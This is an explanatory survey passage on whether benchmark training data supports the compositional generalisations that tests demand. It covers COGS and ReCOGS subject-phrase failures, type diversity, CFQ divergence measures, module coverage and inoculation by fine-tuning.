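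Jabbar and colleagues suggest that the training data may even contradict the intended rule. As a rough illustration, suppose that one English sentence in a thousand had a prepositional phrase on its subject. Kim and Linzen sampled 24,000 sentences for training. If those sentences had been chosen at random from English, the chance of finding no such phrase would be 0.999²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 27 billion. A learner that took the training set for a random sample of English would therefore have good reason to adopt the restricted rule. As with the adjective example, the inference fails only because the researchers left the phrases out on purpose.

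Low scores alone would be weak evidence for any of this. In Kim and Linzen's 2020 experiments, the Transformer also scored 0% on sentences with "Paula", the test that now counts as easy, even though the name had as much support in the training data then as it has now. Wu and colleagues report that Csordás and colleagues raised overall accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81% in 2021 by training for longer and changing how the model represents word positions.

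### Did the logical forms cause the failure?

Wu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the subject-phrase test is not strictly fair, because languages often treat subjects and objects differently and learners presumably discover this partly from what they never hear. But they traced most of the failure on the test to the way COGS numbers its variables.

COGS numbers each variable by the position of its word in the sentence, counting from zero. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the cake is x₃ and the plate is x₆. In "The cake on the table burned", the cake is x₁ and the table is x₄. During training, the model never has to attach a prepositional phrase to x₁. It also never has to begin the main part of the logical form with the term for a prepositional phrase, which the test requires. Wu and colleagues found that none of their model's answers began that way. COGS marks an answer correct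 only if it matches the key exactly, so a model that never begins an answer this way scores zero on these sentences, even if the rest of each answer is right.

These details have nothing to do with meaning, since renaming the variables consistently leaves the meaning the same. To separate them from the structural problem, Wu and colleagues made several changes to the training data:

- They moved some objects to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended". The phrase is still an object, but its variables now have low numbers.
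- They also scattered the filler word "um" through some sentences to shift the numbers further.
- In separate runs, they added participial phrases to subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", with a new label in the logical form.
- In an easier version, the participial phrases had the label that COGS uses for prepositional phrases.

They ran each version 20 times with a Transformer and with an LSTM, an older kind of network, and reported the average accuracy on the subject-phrase test:

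| Training data | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Objects moved to the front | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same, plus filler words | 20.5% | 8.7% |
| Participial phrases with a new label | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| Participial phrases with the existing label | 82.7% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the variable names were mostly responsible. The numbering clearly matters, because moving the objects to the front raised both networks' scores above zero without adding a prepositional phrase to any subject. But a score of around 20% leaves most of the failure unexplained, and the larger gains came from participial phrases, which change more than the numbering.

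Moisio and colleagues tested this by keeping the participial phrases in subjects and removing them from objects. If the phrases helped by making numbers and word order variable, they should still have helped, because the test needs low numbers in the subject. Accuracy fell from 32.0% to 0.2% with the new label, but only from 83.8% to 81.8% with the existing label.

The existing label makes "painting" work just like another preposition, so it gives the model direct evidence about subjects, much as "beside" does. With the new label, the model has to learn that participial and prepositional phrases belong to the same class. It can do so when both occur in objects, but it has much less evidence when the two never occur in the same position.

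ReCOGS corrects the incidental details by replacing the position numbers with random ones and including the moved objects and the filler words, but Transformers trained on it still averaged only 4.5% on the subject-phrase test, and LSTMs 13.4%. These scores don't isolate the effect of the numbering, because random numbers also make it harder to keep track of which variable belongs to which word.

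### Is the architecture the problem?

Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, blame the kind of model. A sequence-to-sequence model turns one string of symbols into another and has no built-in notion of a sentence's structure. All the ordinary models of this kind in their comparison scored 0% on the subject-phrase test. Two parsers that build a tree and compute the meaning from it scored 93% and 78% after training on the same data. (The only sequence-to-sequence model that succeeded had extra training examples generated by a grammar.)

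The parsers' scores show that the training sentences are enough for a learner with the right assumptions, but not that they would be enough for a learner without those assumptions. The same was true of the shared-tree models' results in the 2019 inference experiment.

Yao and Koller report stronger evidence of weak learning in a simpler version of the task, in which the model only labels each word's part of speech. Looking up each word's most common label in the training data gets 92% of the subject-phrase sentences completely right. BART and T5, two Transformers pretrained on English, got none right. For the nine words of "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 produced eleven labels, in an order that would suit a sentence with prepositional phrases on its object. A shortage of data is a poor explanation for this failure, because the training set contains the labels of the individual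 words, and a rule that gives each word one label fits every training example.

In another experiment, they turned COGS sentences into questions, such as "What was burned?" after "The cake on the table burned", and left the same gap in the training data. BART scored 99% and T5 100%. Yao and Koller note that a simple shortcut, copying everything to the left of the verb, works for these questions. It fits the training data and gives the right answer on the test, whereas taking the noun just before the verb also fits the training data but gives the wrong answer. A model can pass or fail with the same gap in its training sentences, depending on which shortcut the output format leads it to learn.

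Yao and Koller also asked where in the network the structure gets lost. A sequence-to-sequence model has an encoder, which represents the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. They trained a small classifier to extract the relations between verbs and nouns from the output of BART's encoder. When the classifier's training included examples of the held-out structures, it got 82% of the subject-phrase sentences right, compared with 25% when random numbers replaced the encoder's output. They concluded that the encoder captures the structure but the decoder fails to use it.

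Jabbar and colleagues see a tension between this conclusion and their surprisal result. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because BART was pretrained on a great deal of English, while Jabbar and colleagues' language model was trained only on ReCOGS sentences. When Yao and Koller trained the classifier on the original COGS data alone, it scored 0%, but the same classifier with the same encoder succeeded once its training data included examples of the structure. A lack of evidence in the training data would explain this at least as well as a weak decoder would.

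Two parsers from 2026 help show what a built-in assumption contributes. Both use a fixed, pretrained BERT and a set of grammatical types that specify whether a word combines with something on its left or on its right. The parser in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) combines the types by fixed rules, while the one in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) has to learn how to combine them. SLOG, an extension of COGS, has 17 structural tests, including one for prepositional phrases on subjects. On that test, the parser with fixed rules scored 92.8%, and the parser with learned rules scored 0% in all ten runs.

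The parser with learned rules got 100% when the prepositional phrase modified an indirect object, which is also a new position. Wei explains the difference by direction. Modifiers occur only to the right of the verb in training, and an indirect object is also to its right, but a subject is to its left. Fixed rules apply equally on both sides, so they supply the missing step. (Wei says that the SLOG training data has no relative clauses or questions, while Moisio and colleagues describe some of both. The disagreement matters little here, since neither account puts prepositional phrases on subjects in training.)

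An architecture with the right assumptions can therefore make up for the gap in the training data. Yao and Koller's broader claim, that structural generalisation is inherently hard for sequence-to-sequence models, needs more support than this. If they are right, better data should not help much either, unless it includes examples of the tested structure itself.

### Adding other kinds of noun phrase

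Moisio and colleagues tested that prediction in September 2026. They define type diversity as the number of different constructors for a type of phrase in the training data, and propose that the difficulty comes from low type diversity. A constructor is a grammatical function that builds phrases of that type. "A cat" and "the mice" come from the same constructor, which joins a noun to an article, while "a cat on a mat" comes from another, which adds a prepositional phrase. The type diversity of noun phrases therefore increases with new ways of building them, not with new nouns.

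By this measure, the lexical and structural tests in COGS were not comparable. The original training data has three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple nouns with an article, and nouns with a prepositional phrase. Its lexical classes have between 20 and about 400 members each. A model can therefore learn that nouns are interchangeable from hundreds of examples, but it has only three kinds of noun phrase from which to learn that noun phrases are interchangeable.

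Moisio and colleagues added other kinds of noun phrase to COGS step by step. They never put a prepositional phrase on a subject. They trained Transformers from scratch 12 times on each version, with these results on the subject-phrase test:

| Training data (each row keeps the earlier additions) | Example of the addition | Accuracy, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase, with more sentences | | 1.7% (±1.7) |
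| Participial phrases on subjects | "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% (±4.3) |
| Participial phrases on objects | "a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% (±8.5) |
| Adjectives | "a small mouse" | 26.0% (±13.7) |
| Relative clauses | "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% (±18.2) |
| Plural nouns | "big dogs" | 69.3% (±12.7) |
| Seven more verb tenses | "will walk" | 73.3% (±10.2) |
| Two artificial structures | "dogs a1 a bone" | 92.4% (±1.9) |

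The additions made the training set about 60% larger, so the researchers also enlarged the original set to match the biggest version, by swapping words in existing sentences. Accuracy only changed from 2.1% to 1.7%, which rules out size as the explanation. (The 2.1% is above zero because they also simplified the logical forms.) The verb tenses are another check, because they add variety but no new kind of noun phrase. Under the hypothesis they should help little, and the four-point gain was well within the variation between runs.

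These results count heavily against a general inability. The same kind of network went from almost complete failure to mostly correct answers without seeing a single example of the tested structure in subject position. (On SCAN, the same researchers found that lexical and structural tests responded to type diversity in much the same way.)

The last step is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. In "dogs a1 a bone", the invented word "a1" links two nouns just as "on" does in "dogs on a bone", and only the label in the logical form differs. Moisio and colleagues count this as structural generalisation because the label is new. But the training data now includes a phrase of nearly the same shape and meaning in a subject, so the model has little left to infer. The 73.3% from natural additions alone is probably a better measure of how much indirect evidence can help.

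The participial phrases share that shape to some extent, and they are also counterexamples to the rule that the noun just before the verb is its subject. In "A dog eating a bone saw a cat", the dog saw the cat. Yet when these phrases occurred only in subjects, they raised accuracy only to 6.2%, so counterexamples to one wrong rule were evidently not enough. The networks did better once participial phrases also occurred in objects, as prepositional phrases already did. That fits the idea that networks learn which phrases are interchangeable from the positions they share.

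The experiment can't show how much each kind of phrase contributes, because every row includes the earlier additions. Accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 18 points with relative clauses. The number of constructors depends on the grammar and, to some extent, on how one counts them. In the grammar that Moisio and colleagues use, the plural is not strictly a new constructor for noun phrases, but they reasonably count it as one because number and articles never occur outside noun phrases in this data.

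The gains were also smaller on SLOG, where adding adjectives, participial phrases and plurals raised accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects from nearly zero to only about 35%. Accuracy on relative clauses in subjects, the same problem with another kind of modifier, rose from 0.0% to 1.8%. Moisio and colleagues acknowledge that type diversity doesn't account for everything, and they found that the order of terms in the logical form made a large difference on some tests.

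### Did the original data support the answer?

Moisio and colleagues say that the original test was reasonable, and that Jabbar and colleagues have shown only that this structural test is harder than particular lexical ones. They are right that low scores cannot prove that the training data doesn't support the generalisation. But the argument that the data underdetermines the rule doesn't depend on scores, and would hold even if every network happened to learn the right rule.

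The success with more varied data shows that the networks can learn the generalisation, but not that the original COGS data supported it. It also shows that a training set can support the generalisation indirectly, without containing the tested structure in its new position, if enough other phrases indicate that noun phrases are interchangeable. The original COGS data has very little of even this indirect support.

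A small example shows what the extra phrases could contribute. Suppose that a learner prefers the shortest grammar that fits. Let S stand for a sentence, V for a verb, N for a plain noun phrase, PP for a prepositional phrase and NP for any noun phrase that the grammar allows as an object. For simple sentences in the original data, the general and restricted rules look like this:

- General: S → NP V NP, NP → N, NP → N PP
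- Restricted: S → N V NP, NP → N, NP → N PP

The two grammars are exactly the same length, so a preference for short grammars does not help the learner to choose. Now let M stand for a new kind of noun phrase that occurs in both subjects and objects:

- General: S → NP V NP, NP → N, NP → M, NP → N PP
- Restricted: S → X V NP, X → N, X → M, NP → X, NP → N PP

The restricted grammar now needs an extra class, X, to keep prepositional phrases out of subjects. This gives it five rules, while the general grammar has four, so the learner picks the general one. The new data still fits both grammars, but the learner's preference for shorter grammars, which did not help before, now leads to the intended answer. Neural networks need not prefer short grammars in this sense. The example only shows how data without the tested structure can still favour one rule.

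A learner with a different bias could draw the opposite conclusion from the same additions. If it treats the absence of a structure as evidence that the structure isn't allowed, then a training set full of modified subjects, none of them with a prepositional phrase, is even better evidence that subjects can't have one. The Transformers did not behave that way. Their accuracy rose with nearly every addition and reached 92.4% in a version that still had no subjects with prepositional phrases. This weakens the suggestion that the data contradicts the intended rule, at least for these networks.

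Under the definition used here, the training data supports the original test only for a learner that assumes subjects and objects are the same kind of phrase. The successful parsers have this assumption built in, so it is fair to mark them down for what they still get wrong. Jabbar and colleagues accept this, and one remedy they propose is telling the model that both positions take ordinary noun phrases. They also recommend pretrained models, one of which reached 76% on the ReCOGS version. Moisio and colleagues call the type diversity of COGS unnaturally low and say that the dataset has been misleading about what Transformers can do.

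The two groups therefore agree more about the evidence than about the meaning of "fair". A score of zero shows that a Transformer trained from scratch on the original data does not already treat subjects and objects alike. The score is poor evidence that such a network cannot learn to do so, and the experiments with more varied phrases suggest that it often can.

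## Can support be measured by degree?

A designer can compute several numbers from a training set and a test set before running any model. Some measure how closely the two sets match in their parts or in how they combine those parts, and one counts the test items that only look new. These numbers help compare different splits of the same data, but none measures support itself, because a training set that leaves the answer open can get the same value as one that makes the answer easier to find.

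### Atom and compound divergence

Two of these measures come from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019), which calls the basic parts of an example "atoms" and their combinations "compounds". Suppose the training set consists of "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set consists of "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets contain the same names, verbs and question patterns equally often, so their atoms match. But their compounds differ, because only the test set pairs "who" with producing and "did" with directing.

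To turn this into a number, let *p*ₖ be the share of item *k* in the training set and *q*ₖ its share in the test set. The divergence is

1 − Σ *p*ₖ^α × *q*ₖ^(1−α),

where the sum runs over all items. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no item in common. In the example, atom divergence is 0. If the only compounds we count are pairs of a question pattern and a verb, compound divergence is 1.

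Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes it matter more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it occurs. Suppose that items A and B each make up half of the test, and that the training set is all A or nearly all A:

| | B absent from training | B is 1% of training |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 (atoms) | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| α = 0.1 (compounds) | 0.46 | 0.13 |

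They applied the measures to CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 English questions, many of them about films. The model must translate each question into a query for Freebase, a database of facts. A program generated the questions from 443 rules, so the researchers know which rules each question uses (the atoms) and how it combines them (the compounds). They give less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside a larger one, to avoid counting the same combination twice.

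An algorithm then built splits to order, adding and removing questions so that both divergences stayed close to a target. With atom divergence at 0.02 or less, the highest compound divergence it reached was about 0.7. The researchers trained three kinds of network on about 96,000 questions from each split, did the same with smaller splits of SCAN, and reported the average accuracy:

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, highest divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, highest divergence |
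|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Between these extremes, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, and differences in length between training and test examples for only 11–22%. On SCAN, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that Furrer and colleagues later found the same pattern in networks designed for compositional generalisation, and that pretraining a Transformer on ordinary text did not remove it.

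The measure also showed that some splits that looked strict were mild. In one CFQ split, no query pattern in the test set occurred in training, yet compound divergence was only 0.008 because nearly all the smaller combinations within those patterns had appeared in training.

Google Research's *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, a short account of the same work, describes a compound divergence close to 1 as a sign of a good test. That is reasonable for CFQ, where two things help keep the test fair. Low atom divergence ensures that the test does not depend on rules that training left out. The designers also wrote each rule to behave the same way in every context, so a learner that assumes this can apply a rule to a new combination.

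English gives no such guarantee. "The sleepy cat" and "the asleep cat" can be equally new compounds, although only one of them is correct.

### When accuracy rises with divergence

Moisio and colleagues found the opposite relationship in September 2026. As well as their COGS experiments on type diversity, they built 120 versions of the SCAN training set and tested Transformers on the same test set each time. They held out three items, each of which appeared in training only in its simplest use:

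- the verb "jump";
- the word "opposite", which combines a verb with a direction;
- an invented word that takes three phrases and puts them in a new order.

They then added other items of the same three types, with up to 90 nonsense verbs, 90 new ways of combining a verb with a direction and 16 new ways of ordering phrases. Crossing the amounts of each type gave the 120 versions, and the researchers trained 14 networks on each version. They kept the size of the training set roughly constant, except in the version with no additions.

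Accuracy on each held-out item rose from about 0–3% when training had few other items of its type to between 60% and 90% when training had many. Atom and compound divergence also rose, and the correlation between compound divergence and accuracy was 0.94 for "jump", 0.96 for "opposite" and 0.89 for the phrase-ordering word.

The formula explains why divergence rose. Suppose a test and its training set both use the same four verbs equally often. The training set then gains 90 verbs that the test never uses, with all 94 equally frequent, so the four tested verbs make up only 4/94 of it. If the tested items fall to a share *r* of the training set and keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is 1 − *r*^α. Here it rises from 0 to 0.79 with the α used for atoms and to 0.27 with the α used for compounds, even though the training set still contains every tested verb.

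A compound divergence of 0.27 can also come from a real gap. If a share *s* of the test is missing from the training set and everything else matches, the divergence is 1 − (1 − *s*)^0.9, which is 0.27 when *s* is about 30%. So a test in which 30% of the combinations are new can have the same compound divergence as one in which none are. When none are new, the extra verbs may even help, as new kinds of noun phrase did on COGS.

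Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure. Their results refute the idea that it captures the main difficulty of compositional generalisation wherever it occurs, but not the original finding on CFQ. Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence at 0.02 or less and drew all their splits from one fixed dataset, so a higher compound divergence mostly meant that the test had more new combinations. Moisio and colleagues kept the test fixed and widened the training data, which also raised atom divergence.

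Experiments with images also suggest that variety matters more than quantity. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy in basic settings dropped by 27–95% on unseen combinations, and that more data of the same kind was not enough to fix this. Networks did better when the number of classes increased and the dataset stayed the same size.

Variety can also lower accuracy when the training set cannot grow. When Moisio and colleagues added 90 new ways of combining a verb with a direction to a training set with 90 extra verbs, accuracy on "jump" fell from 93% to 76%. They attribute the drop to having fewer examples of each item. A single divergence score cannot separate this effect from the benefit of variety. It would be more informative to report how much of the test is missing from the training set, how many similar items the training set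 contains, and how many examples there are of each.

### Compositional and connected support

Theorists have defined support more exactly, but as a condition that a training set either meets or fails. Wiedemer and colleagues say that training data has compositional support if every part that the test uses occurs somewhere in training. For images of two coloured shapes, training must include every shape, size, colour and position that the test uses for each of the two, but it need not include every pairing of the two shapes.

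Their theorem guarantees correct answers on all pairings only if three further conditions hold. The training data has to show enough of each shape, since a shape that is always half hidden behind another cannot be learned completely. The model also has to know how the two shapes combine into one picture, and it has to fit the training data perfectly. (The theorem has some technical conditions as well.)

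Their experiments show how much the second condition matters. They trained models of similar size on images in which one of the shapes always took one of a few basic forms, then tested them on all pairings. They scored the models by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A model with the right way of combining shapes built in scored 0.951. A model without it scored −0.500, although it did well on the kind of images it was trained on.

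In another run, the training images left out a range of horizontal positions for one shape. The overall score fell only from 0.951 to 0.895, but a map of the errors showed that the model failed exactly at the missing positions. An average over the whole test can therefore hide a small region without support.

Training on every part of a task does not always enable a model to handle new combinations of those parts. In *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" that builds each task by adding together modules, which are blocks of network weights. Suppose there are six modules and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student has been trained on every module, but it will probably fail on a task that combines 1 with 6.

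A network's internal units can be in any order without changing its output, as long as the modules in a task use the same order. The training tasks require modules 1, 2 and 3 to share an order, and likewise 4, 5 and 6, but the two groups can have different orders. Two students can therefore fit the training data perfectly and still give different answers when modules 1 and 6 are combined. Adding tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 removes this ambiguity because it requires both groups to use the same order.

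Schug and colleagues say training has connected support when a chain of shared modules links all the training tasks. They prove that if training has both compositional and connected support, a student that has the same design and size as the teacher and fits the training tasks perfectly will solve every other combination. The proof also assumes unlimited examples of each task and some technical conditions. With six modules, five of the 15 possible pairs are enough, and the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

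In this setting, the two conditions are also necessary, since Schug and colleagues can construct a counterexample when either is not met. Even when both are met, a student that is too large can fail to generalise, because it could learn a separate module for each training task without learning what the tasks share.

Ordinary networks can generalise without a modular design if the training data is broad enough. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained standard networks on tasks that combined up to three of 16 modules. On held-out combinations, R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six ways of describing the task to the network. The number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. But they stress that the training tasks must cover the modules sufficiently, since a network cannot learn a module that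 is always absent.

### Module coverage

Pruthi and colleagues treat these conditions as a matter of degree. Their models apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. Module coverage describes how well the training data shows each function in the same positions, and next to the same neighbouring functions, as in the test.

They measure gaps in coverage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(test ‖ training) = Σ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ/*p*ₖ), where *q*ₖ and *p*ₖ are again the shares in the test and training sets. For sequences of *k* functions, there are two versions:

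- Position-wise: *D*ₚₒₛ = (1/*k*) × the sum over positions *j* of KL(functions at position *j* in the test ‖ functions at position *j* in training).
- Pair-wise: *D*ₚₐᵢᵣ = KL(adjacent pairs of functions in the test ‖ adjacent pairs in training).

For example, suppose each sequence has two functions and starts with either "sort" or "filter". "Sort" comes first in 25% of training sequences and 75% of test sequences, and the second position has the same distribution in both sets. The divergence is 0.75 × ln 3 + 0.25 × ln(1/3), or about 0.55, at the first position and 0 at the second, so *D*ₚₒₛ is about 0.27. If "sort" never came first in training, *D*ₚₒₛ would be infinite. A finite value therefore means that every function in a given position in the test also appears in that position in training, which is compositional support position by position.

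Accuracy fell steadily as *D*ₚₒₛ rose. Part of the fall came from having fewer different sequences, because the biased sampling that raised *D*ₚₒₛ also cut their number from 360 to as few as 50. Controls with equally few sequences but no bias showed that coverage still had a clear effect, though a smaller one on the set of ordinary string operations.

The pairwise version is harder to interpret as a measure of support. When sequences have only two functions, each held-out sequence is a pair that never occurs in training, so *D*ₚₐᵢᵣ is infinite by definition. Yet models that learned from intermediate results scored almost perfectly on such sequences.

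Both versions also share a weakness with compound divergence, since adding functions that the test never uses raises the score by making the tested ones rarer in training. Pruthi and colleagues did not add unused functions, so their results do not show whether doing so would raise accuracy, as it did in the SCAN experiments.

### Unseen sequences that do something familiar

Coverage does not reveal whether a held-out sequence is new only in form. Suppose that training contains two sequences, "sort, then mode" and "filter, then shift", and that the test reverses them. "Sort" puts letters in alphabetical order, "mode" returns the most frequent letter, "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. For the input "banana", the results are:

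| Sequence | Set | First step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort, then mode | Training | aaabnn | a |
| Mode, then sort | Test | a | a |
| Filter, then shift | Training | aaa | bbb |
| Shift, then filter | Test | cbobob | oo |

Applying "sort" and "mode" in either order gives the same result, because sorting does not change how often a letter occurs and a single letter is already sorted. Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences composition-equivalent. They define the degree of overlap, δ, as the share of test sequences that have an equivalent in training. Here δ is 1/2.

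This small test is both too easy and unfair if the model sees only final results. A model that ignores the order of the instructions gets "mode, then sort" right without combining anything. For "shift, then filter", the training data does not determine the answer. A learner could suppose that "filter" keeps the vowels and moves them forward one letter, and that "shift" does nothing. That fits the training sequence but gives "bbb" on the test. A score of 50% would then be almost no evidence of whether the model can combine functions.

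To see how much equivalence matters, Pruthi and colleagues trained two kinds of small Transformer. Direct models learned only from final outputs, while step-by-step models also learned from the result of each function. The experiment used two sets of six functions. One set contained ordinary string operations like those above, which produce many equivalences. The other contained random substitution tables, each replacing every letter with a different one. The researchers checked that no two sequences of these tables did the same thing.

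The models were 90–100% accurate on new strings with their training sequences. On held-out sequences of random substitutions, however, direct models scored exactly 0% at every length from two to six functions, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. Adding a function that does nothing created exact equivalences, and direct models then became nearly perfect too.

The experiments with string operations varied the overlap between training and test sequences directly. For sequences of six functions, direct models scored 0.4% with no overlap, 10.0% when half of the test sequences had an equivalent in training, and 78.2% when all of them did. A larger network with 12 layers, tested on random splits, showed the same general pattern as the small ones.

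The "no overlap" condition for string operations removes partial matches as well as exact duplicates. The researchers grouped two sequences together if they gave the same output for at least 1% of 1,000 random inputs, or if a chain of such matches linked them. When they raised this threshold to 95%, direct models scored 84% in the "no overlap" condition because many partial matches remained. The near-zero score at the 1% threshold therefore depends on removing even weak similarities. The random substitutions are clearer evidence because they avoid this complication.

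Those substitutions also allow a check on whether the test was fair to direct models. Suppose that training includes "A, then C", "B, then C" and "B, then D", and the test asks for "A, then D". A learner can work out the answer for any letter in three steps:

1. Look up what "A, then C" makes of the letter.
2. Find the letter that "B, then C" turns into the same result. Because C never sends two letters to the same place, B must do to this letter what A does to the original one.
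3. Look up what "B, then D" makes of the letter found in step 2. That is the answer.

Training contained 24 of the 30 possible two-function sequences, which is enough to provide such a route for every missing sequence, except where training never has A in first position or never has D in second. A learner that assumes each name stands for the same one-to-one substitution wherever it occurs could therefore work out nearly all of the answers from the final outputs. The direct models' score of zero on these short sequences is mainly a failure of learning.

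Step-by-step models have an easier task, because their training shows what each function does, but their scores can mislead in another way. With the string operations, these models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results, because equivalences made shortcuts possible even when the models wrote out their steps. With the substitutions, the final answer and the intermediate results were always either both right or both wrong.

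Pruthi and colleagues also looked for the effect outside artificial tasks. They used Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They chose nine functions, each with six implementations. In separate runs, they put four of the six implementations into the additional training data for none, five or all nine of the functions, then tested the model on the implementations they had held back.

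Accuracy rose substantially for functions that had other implementations in the training data, but only slightly for those that did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not simply matching names to outputs. For a few functions, accuracy also improved without this overlap.

This case is less conclusive than the artificial ones. The programs differ in length, structure and the libraries they use, and two solutions to the same problem may be similar in ways besides what they compute. Pruthi and colleagues accept that equivalence may not be the only cause, but still recommend that a benchmark count a sequence as unseen only if it computes something that no training sequence does. That would stop a model from getting credit for repeating familiar behaviour, but a designer would still have to show that the training data supports the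 new behaviour.

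## After a failure, how can a gap in the data be told from a weakness in the model?

After a model fails a test, a researcher can train it on a few examples of the missing evidence and test it again. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) made this a standard procedure. It attributes the failure to the original training data if the examples fix it, and to the model if they make no difference. This gives a useful first diagnosis, but a quick fix is weaker evidence of an unfair test than it seems.

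### Inoculation by fine-tuning

The method starts from a challenge set, a test set built to probe one phenomenon that ordinary test data rarely contains. It has three steps:

1. Train the model on the original training set, then score it on the original test set and on the challenge set. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training, on a small part of the challenge set. Liu and colleagues used at most 1,000 examples.
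3. Score the model again on the original test set and on the rest of the challenge set.

The name compares the added examples to a small dose of a pathogen. (*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes something different, a prompt that asks for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows less of it later.) Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

| Outcome | Original test | Challenge set | Diagnosis |
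|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays high | Rises to about the same level | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has a weakness |
| 3 | Falls | May or may not rise | The two datasets conflict in some way |

Most of their cases come from natural language inference. They trained two networks of the time on MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 English sentence pairs, and tested them on challenge sets that other researchers had made by altering such pairs.

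One challenge set adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. This doesn't change the right answer, but the networks tended to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. After training on just 100 examples, a network called ESIM had closed over 90% of the gap and still did well on the original test, which is Outcome 1.

Misspellings, such as "ordets" for "orders", led to Outcome 2. Fine-tuning closed little of the gap and left the original score unchanged. A version of ESIM that also processed individual letters did no better, so the problem was not just that the network treated each misspelt word as an unknown one. But 1,000 examples may be too few for some phenomena, so Outcome 2 does not prove that a model is unable to learn them.

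A set of pairs about quantities led to Outcome 3. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but its original score fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that so few examples could teach arithmetic, and they found that three crude rules, applied in order, correctly label 82% of the 7,596 pairs:

| Rule | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than" | Contradiction | 1,235 of 1,235 |
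| The second sentence contains one of the phrases | Neutral | 2,532 of 2,664 |
| Only the first sentence contains one | Entailment | 2,466 of 3,697 |

None of these rules compares two numbers. The network could therefore have closed the gap by learning how the challenge set was written.

In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) report another case of Outcome 3. Their model, a relative of BERT, judged whether statements followed from a table of facts. The researchers edited some statements so that the right answer flipped. Fine-tuning on 100 edited statements raised accuracy on the flipped cases from 51.5% to 57.9%, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test from 74.9% to 67.4%. Fine-tuning on 300 gave almost the same result. The researchers suspect that the model had relied on quirks of the original data that no longer helped with the edited statements.

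### Negation in MoNLI

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) applied the method to negation with a stricter split. "Dance" entails "move", but negation reverses the entailment, so "not move" entails "not dance". The paper's dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, and 1,202 of the pairs contain "not". For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not the reverse. Random guessing would score 50%.

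The models had learned from SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. Geiger and colleagues built MoNLI from SNLI sentences and used only replacement nouns that occur in SNLI, so unfamiliar words can't explain a failure. For the added training, they used 1,002 of the negated pairs and kept the other 200 for testing. They built the two groups around different nouns so that a model couldn't pass by memorising word pairs.

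| Model | SNLI before | MoNLI without "not", before | MoNLI with "not", before | MoNLI with "not", after | SNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 95.5% | 65.9% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 96.2% | 56.9% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.5% |

BERT's 2.2% is far worse than guessing. Its 94.4% shows that it could recognise how the nouns were related, but it answered as if "not" were absent. Training on the added pairs fixed this while barely lowering its SNLI score (Outcome 1). The other three models also learned the negated pairs but lost between 7 and 31 points on SNLI (Outcome 3). All four had the same original and added data, so the outcome also depends on how well a model retains what it learned before.

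A shortage of evidence could plausibly have caused the original failure, since only 38 SNLI pairs have a negation in both sentences. But when Geiger and colleagues added MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, to the training data, the results hardly changed. They suggest that few of those pairs may depend on negation reversing an entailment, but the models may instead have failed to use evidence that was there. The successful fine-tuning is compatible with both explanations.

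Their other runs show that whether training data supports a generalisation depends on what the model has already learned. A pretrained BERT without SNLI training still reached 96.7% on the negated pairs after the added training, while a BERT without any pretraining reached 62.3%. The added pairs don't show how the test nouns are related, so the test is fair to the pretrained model but unfair to the other, which has no way to learn, for example, that a pug is a dog.

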